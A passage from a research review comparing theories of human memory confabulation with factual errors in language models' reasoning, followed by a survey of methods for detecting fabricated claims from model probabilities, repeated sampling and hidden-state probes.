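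This result shows that patients don't fill every gap in memory, but they may still fill some to save face. Nobody is embarrassed to have forgotten an ordinary day decades ago, whereas forgetting when you got married is alarming. There are also exceptions, such as a patient Dalla Barba and Decaix described in 2009 who did confabulate when asked questions of this kind about his own past.

Gap-filling explains some confabulations better than others. Moscovitch thinks it fits HW's story about adoption, but not his original claim that he had been married for four months. Schnider accepts that it accounts for some momentary confabulations, but found no link between gap-filling and the confabulations that patients act on.

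Fotopoulou and colleagues argue that wishes shape what patients confabulate, because many false memories are more pleasant than the truth. But some confabulations are unpleasant, and many are about dull routines. Personality may also matter. Moscovitch cites a 1975 study of people with dementia. Those who had long tended to deny illness and seek prestige were two or three times more likely than others to confabulate.

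Liverani and colleagues tested whether pleasant material affects Schnider's filter by using pleasant and neutral pictures in his task. Healthy volunteers were slightly less accurate with the pleasant pictures, but the brain signal linked to the filter was equally strong for both, which suggests that pleasantness does not stop the filter from working. This is weak evidence against a role for wishes, because seeing a pleasant photograph of a landscape is very different from wishing to be well and back at work. Even Schnider allows that motives may influence what a patient confabulates about after the filter has failed.

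Dalla Barba and La Corte argue that people have a specific form of awareness that places events in their own past, present or future. In confabulating patients this awareness still works, but it treats repeated events as unique. A patient asked about yesterday recalls "dinner at home, as usual" and experiences it as a memory of that particular evening. Unlike the previous explanation, this one does not depend on a failed check. In an experiment by Dalla Barba and La Corte's group, people studied some items once and others four times. Confabulating patients tended to mistake the repeated items for ones they had seen only once, but other amnesic patients did not.

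This account fits the large share of confabulations that come from habits better than it fits complete inventions or false statements about history or geography, which Moscovitch also observed in patients. Dalla Barba and La Corte say that the hippocampus places events in personal time, so people can confabulate only if at least part of it still works. They cite a review of 79 cases, none of which involved hippocampal damage. Schnider disagrees, and says that patients can confabulate even with extensive damage there. The dispute depends partly on whether any of the patients with severe damage had lost the hippocampus completely on both sides.

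### Deciding whether to report a memory

Healthy people also retrieve wrong answers, but they keep many of them to themselves. Koriat and Goldsmith (1996), in *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy*, set out a model of how they do this:

1. The person retrieves the best candidate answer.
2. They assess how likely it is to be right.
3. They compare this confidence with a criterion, the lowest confidence at which they are willing to answer.
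4. They report the answer if their confidence reaches the criterion, and otherwise withhold it.

The criterion depends on what is at stake, so a witness under oath should set it high.

Koriat and Goldsmith distinguish the quantity of a report from its accuracy. Suppose five people were at a meeting and a witness names three of them and no one else. The quantity is 60% and the accuracy is 100%. If the witness adds a fourth person who was not there, the quantity stays at 60% and the accuracy falls to 75%.

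An invented example shows what happens when someone lowers the criterion. A witness answers 100 questions in her head. She is 90% sure of 30 answers, 70% sure of 20, 50% sure of 20 and 20% sure of 30. Her confidence is well calibrated, so she is right on 27, 14, 10 and 6 of them, respectively.

| Lowest confidence she will report | Answers reported | Right | Wrong | Accuracy | Quantity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
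| 80% | 30 | 27 | 3 | 90% | 27% |
| 60% | 50 | 41 | 9 | 82% | 41% |
| 40% | 70 | 51 | 19 | 73% | 51% |
| 0% (she must answer everything) | 100 | 57 | 43 | 57% | 57% |

Each time she lowers the criterion, she gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and a larger share of the added answers are wrong. Going from 80% to 60% adds 14 right answers and 6 wrong ones. Going from 40% to zero adds 6 right answers and 24 wrong ones.

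Real experiments show a similar pattern. When researchers press people to recall more words from a list, most of the extra words are wrong. Koriat and Goldsmith compared people who could skip questions with people who had to answer all of them. In recall tests, those who could skip were 61–89% more accurate. In one condition, people earned money for each right answer but lost all of it if they gave a single wrong one. A quarter made no errors, though the group as a whole also gave fewer right answers.

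A high criterion helps only if more confident answers are more likely to be right. Suppose the witness has the same memory, but 57% of her answers are right at every level of confidence. If she reports only her 30 most confident answers, about 17 will be right and 13 wrong. Her accuracy stays at 57% wherever she sets the criterion, so raising it only reduces the number of answers she reports. If she could tell right answers from wrong ones perfectly, she could report all 57 right answers and no wrong ones.

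Confabulation could therefore arise in at least two ways within this model. A patient might have doubts but answer anyway, or might be confident in false memories. Telling patients to answer only when sure should help in the first case but do little in the second, because those patients are already sure. HW's answers look more like the second case.

People can also stay accurate by being less precise, as Goldsmith and Koriat (2008) emphasize in a later version of the model. A witness who is unsure whether a car was dark blue or black can truthfully say that it was dark.

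### How producing an answer can create a belief

In the reporting model, people's confidence comes before their answer. But giving an answer can also change what they later believe, even when they knew at first that they were making it up.

In 2001 Maria Zaragoza and colleagues showed volunteers a film clip and then made them answer questions about things that had not happened in it, guessing if they did not know. For example, an interviewer asked where a character was bleeding after a fall, although he had not bled. The interviewer confirmed some of the guesses and responded neutrally to others. A week later, volunteers were more likely to falsely remember the guesses that the interviewer had confirmed than the others, and were more confident about them. One to two months later, they were also more likely to mention the confirmed guesses without prompting.

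Chrobak and Zaragoza (2008) made volunteers invent whole events about a film they had seen. The volunteers strongly resisted, and after a week few believed what they had invented. But after eight weeks they freely reported nearly half of the invented events as part of the film, including some they had correctly rejected at the earlier test. A natural explanation from source monitoring is that people remember the content of the story for longer than they remember making it up.

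Imagining an event can have a similar but weaker effect, which psychologists call imagination inflation. In 1996 Garry, Manning, Loftus and Sherman asked people how likely it was that various things had happened to them as children, such as breaking a window with their hand. Two weeks later, the volunteers imagined some of these events and then rated them all again. Confidence that they had broken a window rose in 24% of those who had imagined it and 12% of those who had not.

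The second group matters because low ratings tend to rise somewhat when people rate the same thing again. People can also become more confident that an event happened without forming a false memory of it, and some of the events may really have happened. Goff and Roediger (1998) avoided that uncertainty by using actions carried out in the laboratory, such as breaking a toothpick. The more often people imagined an action they had not performed, the more likely they were to say later that they had performed it.

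### Training patients to check

If confabulation comes from a failure to check, patients might improve with practice at checking. Triviño, Ródenas and colleagues (2017), in *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury*, tested this with 20 patients who had confabulated for at least three months. Ten had nine training sessions over three weeks, and the other ten spent those weeks on a waiting list.

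In each session, patients studied 12 items, such as words, news stories or family photographs. They then recalled the items immediately and again after ten minutes, and said where each memory had come from. The therapist told them about every error and showed them the original material as proof. She also told them to think before answering and that it was better to give no answer than to guess. The researchers measured the results in separate sessions with new material and no feedback:

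| Average per patient | Trained, before → after | Waiting list, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Confabulations | 30.0 → 8.1 | 29.9 → 35.5 |
| Correct answers | 22.0 → 42.6 | 20.9 → 22.0 |
| No answer | 26.3 → 22.3 | 29.5 → 19.2 |
| Errors about a memory's source | 25.1 → 12.2 | 25.7 → 30.2 |

After training, patients gave nearly twice as many correct answers without staying silent more often. Correct answers rose from about 42% to about 84% of all the answers they gave. A stricter criterion for answering cannot explain this alone, because it would have made them withhold more answers. The training must also have improved how they studied the material, searched their memories or judged what they found.

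Five patients from the waiting list later had the training, and their confabulations fell to an average of 11.0. Before training, all 15 patients who received it had acted on false beliefs in daily life. Afterwards only two still did, and only occasionally. Their general ability to learn and recall new material remained poor on standard tests, so recovery from amnesia does not explain the improvement.

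Triviño and colleagues suggest that many of the patients could still check their memories but did not do so because nothing felt doubtful. This fits Turner and Coltheart's account, in which conscious checking depends on an earlier warning. The speed of the improvement also supports their suggestion, since three weeks is a short time to rebuild an ability destroyed by brain damage. But the training combined attention, recall, source judgements and feedback, so the trial cannot show which of these caused the improvement.

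The effect is strikingly large, but the trial was small and the researchers did not assign patients to groups at random. For some of the trial, they assigned patients by where they lived. The waiting-list patients also had no comparable sessions with a therapist, so extra attention and practice at memory tests may explain part of the gain. Evidence that the gain lasts comes from only five patients, tested between 3 and 18 months later.

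After three weeks, the patients on the waiting list confabulated more and gave fewer non-answers. Triviño and colleagues suspect that confabulating without reliable correction makes the problem worse. They argue that relatives often cannot provide it, because they rarely have proof at hand and the patient can explain away their objections with another confabulation.

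## Where the human theories fit language models and where they do not

The trace in which gpt-oss-20b went from "maybe in 2005" to "fairly sure" resembles HW's story about adopting his grown-up children. The model and HW each gave a wrong answer first and then invented support for it, with no sign of an intent to deceive. Resemblances like this have led many writers to say that language models confabulate. Whether the theories of human confabulation explain the models' errors is a separate question, which researchers can partly test because the theories make different predictions about longer reasoning.

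### The dispute over the word

Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, proposed replacing "hallucination" with "confabulation". A hallucination is a perception of something that is not there, and they argue that a language model perceives nothing but makes things up, like a patient who gives false details without recognizing them as false. They conceded that "confabulation" is less familiar and less vivid, and said they did not mean to attribute human traits to models. They compared a model to the brain's left hemisphere working without the right, and a person who reviews its output to the missing right hemisphere, rather than drawing on theories of memory checking. Their analogy is an argument for human oversight, but it implies nothing about the effect of longer reasoning.

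In *Confabulation: The Surprising Value of Large Language Model Hallucinations*, Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024) add that the word "confabulation" is more considerate of people with mental illness, and that healthy people confabulate too. They also think confabulation can be useful as a form of storytelling. In three sets of dialogues, false replies resembled stories more than true ones did. The difference was tiny in one set (0.66 against 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1), and in another set people had written the original replies, so these results are weak evidence about how models produce errors.

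The main objection to "confabulation" is that the word makes models sound too human. Sui and colleagues describe a 2023 debate, between Hatem and colleagues and Brender, about whether that is worse than the stigma attached to "hallucination". De Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026), in *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, use "confabulation" but limit the comparison to behaviour. They write that patients and models both fill gaps with coherent falsehoods, but that the mechanisms are "fundamentally different". Models lack episodic memory (memory of events in one's own life) and executive control. Berberette, Hutchins and Sadovnik (2024), in *Redefining "Hallucination" in LLMs*, accept the word as a general label but divide the errors more finely, using six psychological terms.

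Technical papers also define the word in conflicting ways. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024) applies it to wrong answers that change with irrelevant details, such as the random seed used to generate the text. For example, a model asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets may correctly answer KRAS G12C on one attempt and wrongly answer KRAS G12D on the next.

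In October 2026 Kim and colleagues proposed almost the opposite definition. They would reserve "confabulation" for confident errors that survive every rewording, instruction and sampling setting the researchers try. If any of these produces the right answer, they call the error a "semantic illusion". The name comes from a trick question about how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, which people answer with "two" even though they know the ark was Noah's. The sotorasib error is therefore a confabulation by the 2024 definition and a semantic illusion by the 2026 one.

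Kim and colleagues sorted two small models' errors on trivia questions this way, classing 62% as semantic illusions, 36% as confabulations and 2% as expressed uncertainty. When they added an instruction inviting the models to say "I don't know", confabulations fell to 4% and expressed uncertainty rose to 32%. The models apparently had some usable signal of when they lacked an answer. But the sorting rule exaggerates the change, because one uncertain response to any version of a question removes that question from the confabulation group. Similarly, one lucky guess turns a confabulation into a semantic illusion.

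The test did not vary thinking, so it would treat a fact that a model can recall only by thinking as inaccessible. That could matter a great deal for reasoning models, since GPT-5 could recall more than a fifth of the WikiProfile facts only when thinking. The proposed use of "confabulation" also fits the clinical evidence poorly. Kim and colleagues link the word to absent or inaccessible memories, but patients often confabulate about events that they stored normally before their brain damage. Failing to find a stored fact because of a poor search is closer to Moscovitch's account of confabulation, but under the new scheme it would often be classified as a semantic illusion.

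### A lower criterion or higher confidence

In Koriat and Goldsmith's model, the criterion is the confidence needed before answering. If longer reasoning lowers this criterion, a language model should give more right answers and more wrong ones, and the added answers should be less reliable than the rest. GPT-5 roughly followed this pattern on SimpleQA when reasoning effort rose from low to high. gpt-oss-20b added many wrong answers and hardly any right ones, which also fits a lower criterion if it had almost no knowledge about the questions it had been declining.

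A change of criterion alone cannot explain the step from no thinking to brief thinking. With brief thinking, GPT-5 gave more right answers and fewer wrong ones, whereas a change of criterion would move both numbers in the same direction. Thinking must have helped the model retrieve facts or judge its answers. The theory also does not predict whether longer reasoning should raise or lower the criterion. Grok-3 mini abstained more at high effort, as if its criterion had risen.

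A model would also answer more questions if its criterion stayed the same and its confidence rose. Suppose a model answers only when it is at least 60% confident. At low effort it is 50% confident of a date, so it abstains. At high effort it might give the date because its criterion has dropped to 50%, or because its confidence has risen to 65% without any new evidence. The second case is closer to human confabulation, in which people are sure of false memories.

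Tests of o3-mini provide some evidence that longer reasoning leads to more confident errors. At high effort, the model was more confident in its wrong answers in Mei and colleagues' tests and gave more wrong answers in Zhao and colleagues' tests. The two teams used different prompts, and neither measured both effects together. To separate the possible explanations, researchers could have a model answer every question at both high and lower effort and state its confidence, then repeat the test with abstention allowed.

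### Errors that survive checking

Applied to a chain of thought, the simplest version of Moscovitch's theory of unchecked memories predicts an early error that the model never revisits.

Only half of this prediction holds. gpt-oss-20b's wrong answers did appear early in its traces at high effort, but models often return to their errors. In Lu and colleagues' experiment, the traces that ended in false answers contained more reflection than the others. The model generated text questioning its claims, but these checks did not work. This may be partly because a model that cannot recall a date often has no other fact to check its guess against, whereas HW at least knew that he had grown-up children.

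In Turner and Coltheart's theory, nothing marks the false memory as doubtful. This fits less well, because gpt-oss-20b expressed doubt several times and still gave a false answer. Yoon and colleagues' editing experiment suggests that such expressions of doubt affect a model's later confidence, so they may be more than a style of writing picked up in training.

### Mistaking a guess for a fact

Source-monitoring theory predicts that a model will treat its own earlier guess as something it has read or been told. A longer trace gives it more chances to do this. Gemini 2.5 Flash's invented news reports and gpt-oss-20b's claim to have read AAAI's list of Fellows fit this prediction, but they are only isolated examples.

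In *Honest Lying*, Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026) found something similar in an agent that kept notes. The agent ran on GPT-3.5, an old model, and carried out tasks in a simulated household. After each failure, it wrote a note about what had gone wrong and was given that note on the next attempt. In 16 of the 50 tasks that produced notes, at least half of the later notes nearly repeated earlier ones. None of the 121 notes from those tasks named the right object. In one task, the agent had to put a cool mug in a coffee machine. All 14 of its notes were about a tomato and a microwave, even though it had received the correct instructions at the start of every attempt.

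Dixit and colleagues call this a failure of reality monitoring, because the agent relied on its own false account instead of the instructions in front of it. The notes clearly hurt performance in only two tasks. The agent solved both at the first attempt without notes, but only after seven or eight attempts with them. It failed the other 14 even without notes, so those tasks were probably too hard for it. The newer GPT-4o-mini named the right object every time but solved only two of the 16 tasks.

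### Whether models can tell their own words from a user's

*Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) tested source monitoring directly by adapting an experiment designed for people to six open models: four versions of Gemma 3, Llama 3.3 70B and a version of Llama 4. In some trials the model received a pair of words and repeated the second. In others it received only the first word and came up with the second itself. The model then said whether it had been given the second word or had come up with it, and rated its confidence from 1 to 6.

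When asked about the source within the same trial, the models identified their own words every time. In a second experiment, they went through a whole block of pairs before being asked about sources. Without feedback, they then correctly identified only 38% of their own words, compared with 76% of the supplied ones.

With two possible answers, 38% is worse than guessing, which suggests a bias towards answering "external". A model that ignored the evidence and answered "external" 70% of the time would get 70% of the supplied words right and 30% of its own. To separate bias from a real ability to tell the sources apart, Ranjan and colleagues used d′, which is zero when a model cannot distinguish them. After the delay, most of the models scored close to zero. One version of Gemma labelled all of its own words as external in 376 of 400 conversations.

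Most of these models were therefore no worse at recognizing their own words than supplied ones. They could barely distinguish the two, and usually answered "external". This is still a failure of source monitoring, and a bias towards "external" would make a guess look like a fact. Llama 3.3 70B was the exception, with a d′ of about 2.0 in the shorter conversations, equivalent to 84% correct for a judge with no bias, and about 1.6 in the longer ones. The perfect scores in the first experiment are also less impressive than they look, because the models leaned towards answering "internal" in that experiment.

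The delay also weakened the link between confidence and accuracy. In the first experiment, models were more confident when they were right. In the second, accuracy did not predict confidence once the researchers allowed for other factors, and confidence depended most on which model was answering. Telling the models after each answer whether they were right did not restore the link. With this feedback, Llama 3.3 became slightly better at telling the sources apart in the shorter conversations, but it now tended to be more confident when it was wrong. People also lean towards "external" in tests with similar word pairs, and for words they have imagined, they are as sure of their wrong answers about the source as of their right ones.

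This is the closest existing test of the source-monitoring prediction, but it differs from a reasoning trace in several ways. The researchers did not test long reasoning, and most of the models are small by current standards. They used word pairs, which make no claim about the world, and asked models to tell their own words from someone else's, whereas a model reasoning about a date has to tell its own guess from its own knowledge. The researchers also kept the software's default limit on how much text the models could take in. If the longer conversations exceeded that limit, the models no longer had access to the earliest pairs.

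### Disowning words the model did not choose

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested whether Claude models could recognize when someone else had written their reply. The model read a sentence and had to say what word came to mind, but Lindsey replaced its reply with a random word such as "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say that, Claude Opus 4.1 typically answered that it was an accident.

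Lindsey then added a pattern of activity that represents "bread" to the model's internal state as it processed the original sentence. The text of the conversation was the same, but the model now often accepted "bread" as its own choice and made up a reason for having thought of it. Across 50 sentence-word combinations, the model disowned the word less often with the matching pattern than with a pattern for another word. Adding the "bread" pattern after the forced reply had no similar effect. The model therefore seems to have compared the word with what it had earlier been about to say, and not only with the text.

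This kind of check resembles reality monitoring, but it tests whether the model intended a word, and a model can intend a false claim. gpt-oss-20b generated "2005" itself, so comparing the date with its earlier predictions would probably not have flagged it.

Lindsey cautions that the ability is highly unreliable and that models never encounter this kind of interference in ordinary use. The experiment relied on one or a few prompts, and the added patterns may mean more to the model than the intended word. The effect was strongest in Opus 4 and 4.1, and the mechanism behind it may be shallow and narrow. In Opus 4.1, interference worked best about halfway through the network's layers, but in a related test, where the model had to notice and name an added concept, it worked best about two thirds of the way through. This difference suggests several specialized mechanisms rather than one general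 monitor.

Other researchers have focused on that related test, which Opus 4.1 passed only about 20% of the time. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that a model could pass by detecting that something is unusual, without detecting interference with its internal state. They added trials in which the prompt alone pushed a model towards a concept, and four open models often reported these as interference. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) reports evidence of real detection in open models, though the results depend heavily on the prompt. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), giving Llama 70B a document about introspection cut its accuracy from 75% to 38%, but a similar document helped a Qwen model. Singh's team did not examine the experiment with forced words. Their objection is weaker there, because an unrelated pattern is also unusual but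 had less effect than the matching one.

In a follow-up on open models, *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) measured how certain the models were about the next token as they read different texts. Each of five chat models was more certain when reading its own answers than when reading another model's answers to the same prompts. The effect was close to zero in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest at about 70 billion. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B did not show it, so training after the initial text-prediction stage seems to produce it. Models can thus detect that a text is their own without being asked, but this makes them more certain about what comes next. If the same happens with false claims in a reasoning trace, it would help those claims persist, but G. and Lindsey did not test factual claims.

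They also asked Llama 3.1 70B directly whether someone else had written the beginning of its answer. The model used a different mechanism for this. After it had finished answering, the researchers replaced its stored representation of the user's request with one from a different request. This could reverse the model's verdict even though the answer had not changed, so the model must have compared the answer with the request only when asked. Such a check would not catch an error in a reasoning trace unless something prompted the model to run it.

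### Where the comparison breaks down

Chrobak and Zaragoza's volunteers had probably forgotten that they invented their stories, but a reasoning model normally has access to its whole trace. When gpt-oss-20b wrote "fairly sure", its earlier "maybe" was still in the trace. If the model treated its guess as a fact, the cause was how it used the trace, not the loss of the earlier text.

Patients mostly confabulate about their own lives, but a language model has no personal past to remember. It learns facts from text, usually without keeping a record of where each came from. Berberette and colleagues describe a small Llama 2 model that explained what detritivores are (animals that feed on dead matter) and, when asked for a source, cited a nonexistent paper. They call this source amnesia, but amnesia implies that the model once knew the source. Similarly, gpt-oss-20b probably had no memory of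 reading an announcement, rather than a memory that it misjudged.

Theories about personal time, such as those of Schnider and of Dalla Barba and La Corte, do little to explain errors on closed-book questions, because an answer such as the year of an award is the same whenever someone asks. A model's errors are probably most like the false statements about history and geography that Moscovitch observed in some patients.

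Another important difference is that language models are trained with rewards. Patients begin to confabulate after an injury or illness, whereas a language model may guess because guessing earned points in training. Damage to a memory check is not a plausible explanation for the gap in abstention between o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini. Koriat and Goldsmith's model fits this case better than the clinical theories do because it includes rewards and penalties. But their volunteers could adjust to new stakes as soon as they heard them, while a language model brings habits from its training to every question.

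Most theories of confabulation also assume that one process produces memories and another checks them, so the second can fail while the first still works. It is unclear whether language models are divided this way. Lindsey cites a case study in which one mechanism judged whether a model knew of a person or thing, and a seemingly separate one retrieved facts about it. Singh and colleagues set a higher standard for evidence of monitoring. They point out that a simple rule, reporting interference whenever a model's internal activity passes some threshold, could often be right without representing anything about the model's own states. If models have only narrow checks of this kind, an uncorrected falsehood in a trace does not necessarily mean that anything has broken down, because the model may never have had a general ability to check its facts.

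## Detecting fabricated claims from a model's internal signals

Even if a language model has no general ability to check its own facts, a separate program could look for signs that the model is guessing. The program would not need to know the right answer, and it might catch a false claim before the user sees it. Researchers have built many such detectors but have tested few of them on factual claims inside long reasoning.

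### What a monitor can read and when it can act

Before a model writes each token, it converts the text so far into lists of numbers called hidden states, one layer of the network at a time. It then uses the last layer's hidden states to calculate a probability for every possible next token. A monitor can read the hidden states or the probabilities while the model is writing, so it could interrupt a chain of thought. Another kind of monitor compares several responses to the same question, so it can act only after they are complete.

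Yu and colleagues point out that reading internal signals requires access from the provider. Developers can monitor their own models this way, and outsiders can monitor open ones. Users of a commercial chatbot usually can't, but they can compare its final answers, which works with any model.

Researchers usually report a detector's AUROC, the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen false claim a higher risk score than a randomly chosen true one. A detector that guesses has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUROC of 1.

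### Uncertainty over the next word

The cheapest signal is how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. The usual measure is entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of token i. Suppose a model is about to write a year. If it gives one year 97% and three others 1% each, the entropy is about 0.17. If it gives all four years 25% each, the entropy is 1.39, which suggests that it is guessing. A related measure, perplexity, uses only the probability of the token that the model wrote.

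Both measures give a score for every token with almost no extra computation, but they mix uncertainty about facts with uncertainty about wording. After "She was born in", a model may split its probability between a city and a year even if it would state both correctly. More seriously, a false answer can score as certain only because the model is repeating its reasoning trace, as Welch and colleagues argued about token probabilities.

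### Disagreement between repeated answers

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning rather than wording. The model answers the same question several times, a second program groups the answers by meaning, and entropy is calculated over the groups instead of over tokens.

As an invented example, a model says ten times where a little-known novelist was born. Six answers mean Lyon ("Lyon", "in Lyon, France", "She was born in Lyon" and so on), three mean Marseille and one means Nice. The shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so the semantic entropy is

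−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.90.

The entropy would be 0 if all ten answers meant Lyon and 2.30 if they named ten different cities. Without grouping the answers by meaning, ten different ways of saying "Lyon" would also score 2.30, wrongly suggesting that the model was very uncertain.

The method produces one score per question. A model that gives the same false answer every time scores 0, so the method misses consistent errors. It also requires several responses and does not by itself show which claim in a long response is false.

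### Probes on hidden states

A probe is a small classifier that reads the hidden states directly. The simplest kind gives each number in a hidden state h a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

p = σ(w · h + b)

The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Researchers find the weights w and the constant b by training the probe on text in which they have marked the false parts.

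Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations as a model writes them. They had models write long, detailed answers, and Claude 4 Sonnet searched the web to label each name or date as supported or not. Each one's risk score was the highest score of any token in it. They also trained a stronger type of probe that slightly adjusts the model itself. These are the AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B:

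| Test | Token entropy | Semantic entropy | Simple probe | Probe with model adjustments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Long medical answers | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| TriviaQA | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Mathematics problems | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The probes had the largest advantage on long answers. The training data included no mathematics problems and none of the medical prompts, so the probes had learned something broader than their training topics. However, the labels were imperfect. When the researchers planted 904 errors in text based on Wikipedia, their labelling system caught 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unaltered names and dates. The probes are also designed to detect invented items, so they may miss a false claim that links two real ones, such as a book and an author who didn't write it.

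In another experiment, the system stopped and abstained whenever the probe's score for a token passed a threshold. On SimpleQA, Llama 3.3 70B normally attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. The probe made the remaining answers more reliable, but reducing false answers meaningfully also eliminated about half of the correct ones.

Obeso and colleagues tested the probe on individual claims in long answers, but not on the traces of reasoning models. For mathematics, they gave each solution a single score, so the test does not show whether the probe can identify which step is wrong.

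Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, question how much hidden states help detect errors. When they added hidden states to a strong detector that already combined the information available from a model's output, AUROC rose by only about 0.004 on open-ended questions and 0.039 on multiple-choice ones. Obeso and colleagues compared their probes with single measures of uncertainty, so part of the probes' advantage in the table might disappear against a combined detector.

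### How recognizing a name can lead to a false answer

Probes show that hidden states contain information about errors, but they don't show how the model uses it. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found patterns of activity that indicate whether a model recognizes a person or thing. Altering these patterns changed whether the model declined to answer.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced a fuller version of this mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They worked with "features", patterns of internal activity that tend to correspond to recognizable concepts. Their account has four steps:

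1. Any question from a user activates "can't answer" features, so declining is the default.
2. An unfamiliar name strengthens them.
3. A familiar name activates "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" features.
4. Once these are weak enough, the model answers.

The model answered basketball when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but gave an apology instead of an answer when asked about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features during the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, such as chess.

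The same thing can happen without interference. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. Some "known answer" features were active, apparently because the model recognized Karpathy's name, even though it could not recall a paper he had written. When the researchers suppressed those features strongly enough, the model declined to answer.

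These features were weaker for Karpathy than for Jordan, so their strength might serve as a warning, but a few examples can't show how reliable that warning would be. The account is also incomplete, because activating the "unknown name" features did not make the model decline the question about Jordan, and the interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity.

If reasoning models have a similar mechanism, a trace that mentions familiar names could suppress the default refusal without supplying the missing fact. That might help explain why some models abstain less when they think longer. Lindsey and colleagues did not test this, and their method does not yet suit long traces. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), understanding the circuits behind a prompt of only tens of words takes a few hours of human effort.

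### How reasoning can hide the warning signs

Cheng, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models*, tested whether detectors still work when a model reasons before answering. They first used multiple-choice questions and measured how well the probabilities of the options separated right answers from wrong ones. These are the results for a small distilled version of DeepSeek-R1:

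| Test | Accuracy, direct → reasoning | AUROC, direct → reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 67% → 88% | 0.78 → 0.70 |
| CommonsenseQA | 59% → 72% | 0.73 → 0.68 |
| MMLU (many subjects) | 55% → 77% | 0.72 → 0.64 |

Reasoning made the model more accurate but its remaining errors harder to detect. On the science questions, average entropy fell by more than 90%, and the model gave high probabilities even to its wrong answers. Reasoning also cut the errors on that test from 33% of the questions to 12%. Some of the fall in AUROC may have occurred because the errors it removed were mainly the ones that were easiest to detect.

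The researchers then tested eight detection methods on open-ended questions and news summaries. AUROC fell with reasoning in 440 of 768 comparisons, or 57%. This is limited evidence that reasoning makes detection harder, because about half would fall by chance if reasoning made no difference, and many of the comparisons share the same models and questions. Detection using perplexity got worse in 64 of 96 comparisons, while detection using EigenScore, which measures how much repeated answers vary, got worse in 48 of 96.

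In some cases, asking a model to rate its own answer worked particularly badly. One model gave a wrong answer about Walter Matthau's first film. With reasoning, its stated certainty rose from 0.2 to 1.0, and it wrote that its answer was based on "reliable sources such as IMDb and Wikipedia". Repeated sampling still gave some sign of the error, because the correct film, *The Kentuckian*, came up in 3 of 15 attempts.

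### Comparing several traces

RACE applies repeated sampling to the reasoning as well as the answer. Wang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Joint Evaluation of Answer and Reasoning Consistency for Hallucination Detection*, designed it for cases in which a model keeps reaching the same answer with different reasoning. In one example, three of four responses named New York City, but their reasoning traces contained conflicting and often false reasons for it.

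The model answers once in the normal way and five more times with random variation. A smaller model reduces each trace to the steps that lead to its answer, and RACE adds up four scores:

- how often steps in the main trace contradict the other traces
- how much the final answers disagree
- how poorly the main trace predicts the other answers
- what share of the names and other specific items in the full trace is missing from the shortened one, as a sign of speculation

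RACE had the highest AUROC in 23 of 24 comparisons across six reasoning models and four sets of factual questions. On TriviaQA it scored between 0.81 and 0.91, while SINdex, a newer method related to semantic entropy that uses only final answers, scored between 0.77 and 0.89. The original semantic entropy did much worse, scoring 0.60 to 0.65 on the five models where it could be tested. So disagreement between answers was still informative, but the original way of measuring it worked poorly on these models.

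Most of RACE's benefit came from the first two scores. On the multi-step questions of HotpotQA, the score for contradictions between traces had an AUROC of 0.75–0.80 on its own, compared with 0.78–0.81 for all four scores together. The share of missing items was barely better than guessing.

RACE raised the average response time from 31 to 46 seconds. That understates the added computation, because the model generated the extra responses in parallel and wrote roughly six times as much text. RACE also evaluates only the final answer. It uses the intermediate claims as evidence but does not report which of them are false.

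### Following one trace step by step

*Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that judges intermediate claims. After each sentence, one probe estimates whether that sentence contains false or unsupported information, and a second estimates whether the reasoning so far depends on such information. The second probe's score can rise quickly after an error and usually falls only after several sound steps. At the end of the trace, the detector also uses this score to judge the final answer.

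The researchers collected more than 10,000 traces, and Claude 4.5 labelled each sentence. These are the AUROCs for the new probes and for the best of the other methods they tried:

| Model | Individual sentences, new / best other | Final outcome, new / best other |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.88 / 0.83 | 0.73 / 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.87 / 0.82 | 0.81 / 0.79 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled Llama 8B | 0.93 / 0.91 | 0.92 / 0.91 |

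The improvement was smallest for the distilled model, the only one of the three trained to reason at length. The labels may also make the task look easier than it is. They depended in part on whether the final answer was right, so a probe could score well on individual sentences partly by predicting that outcome.

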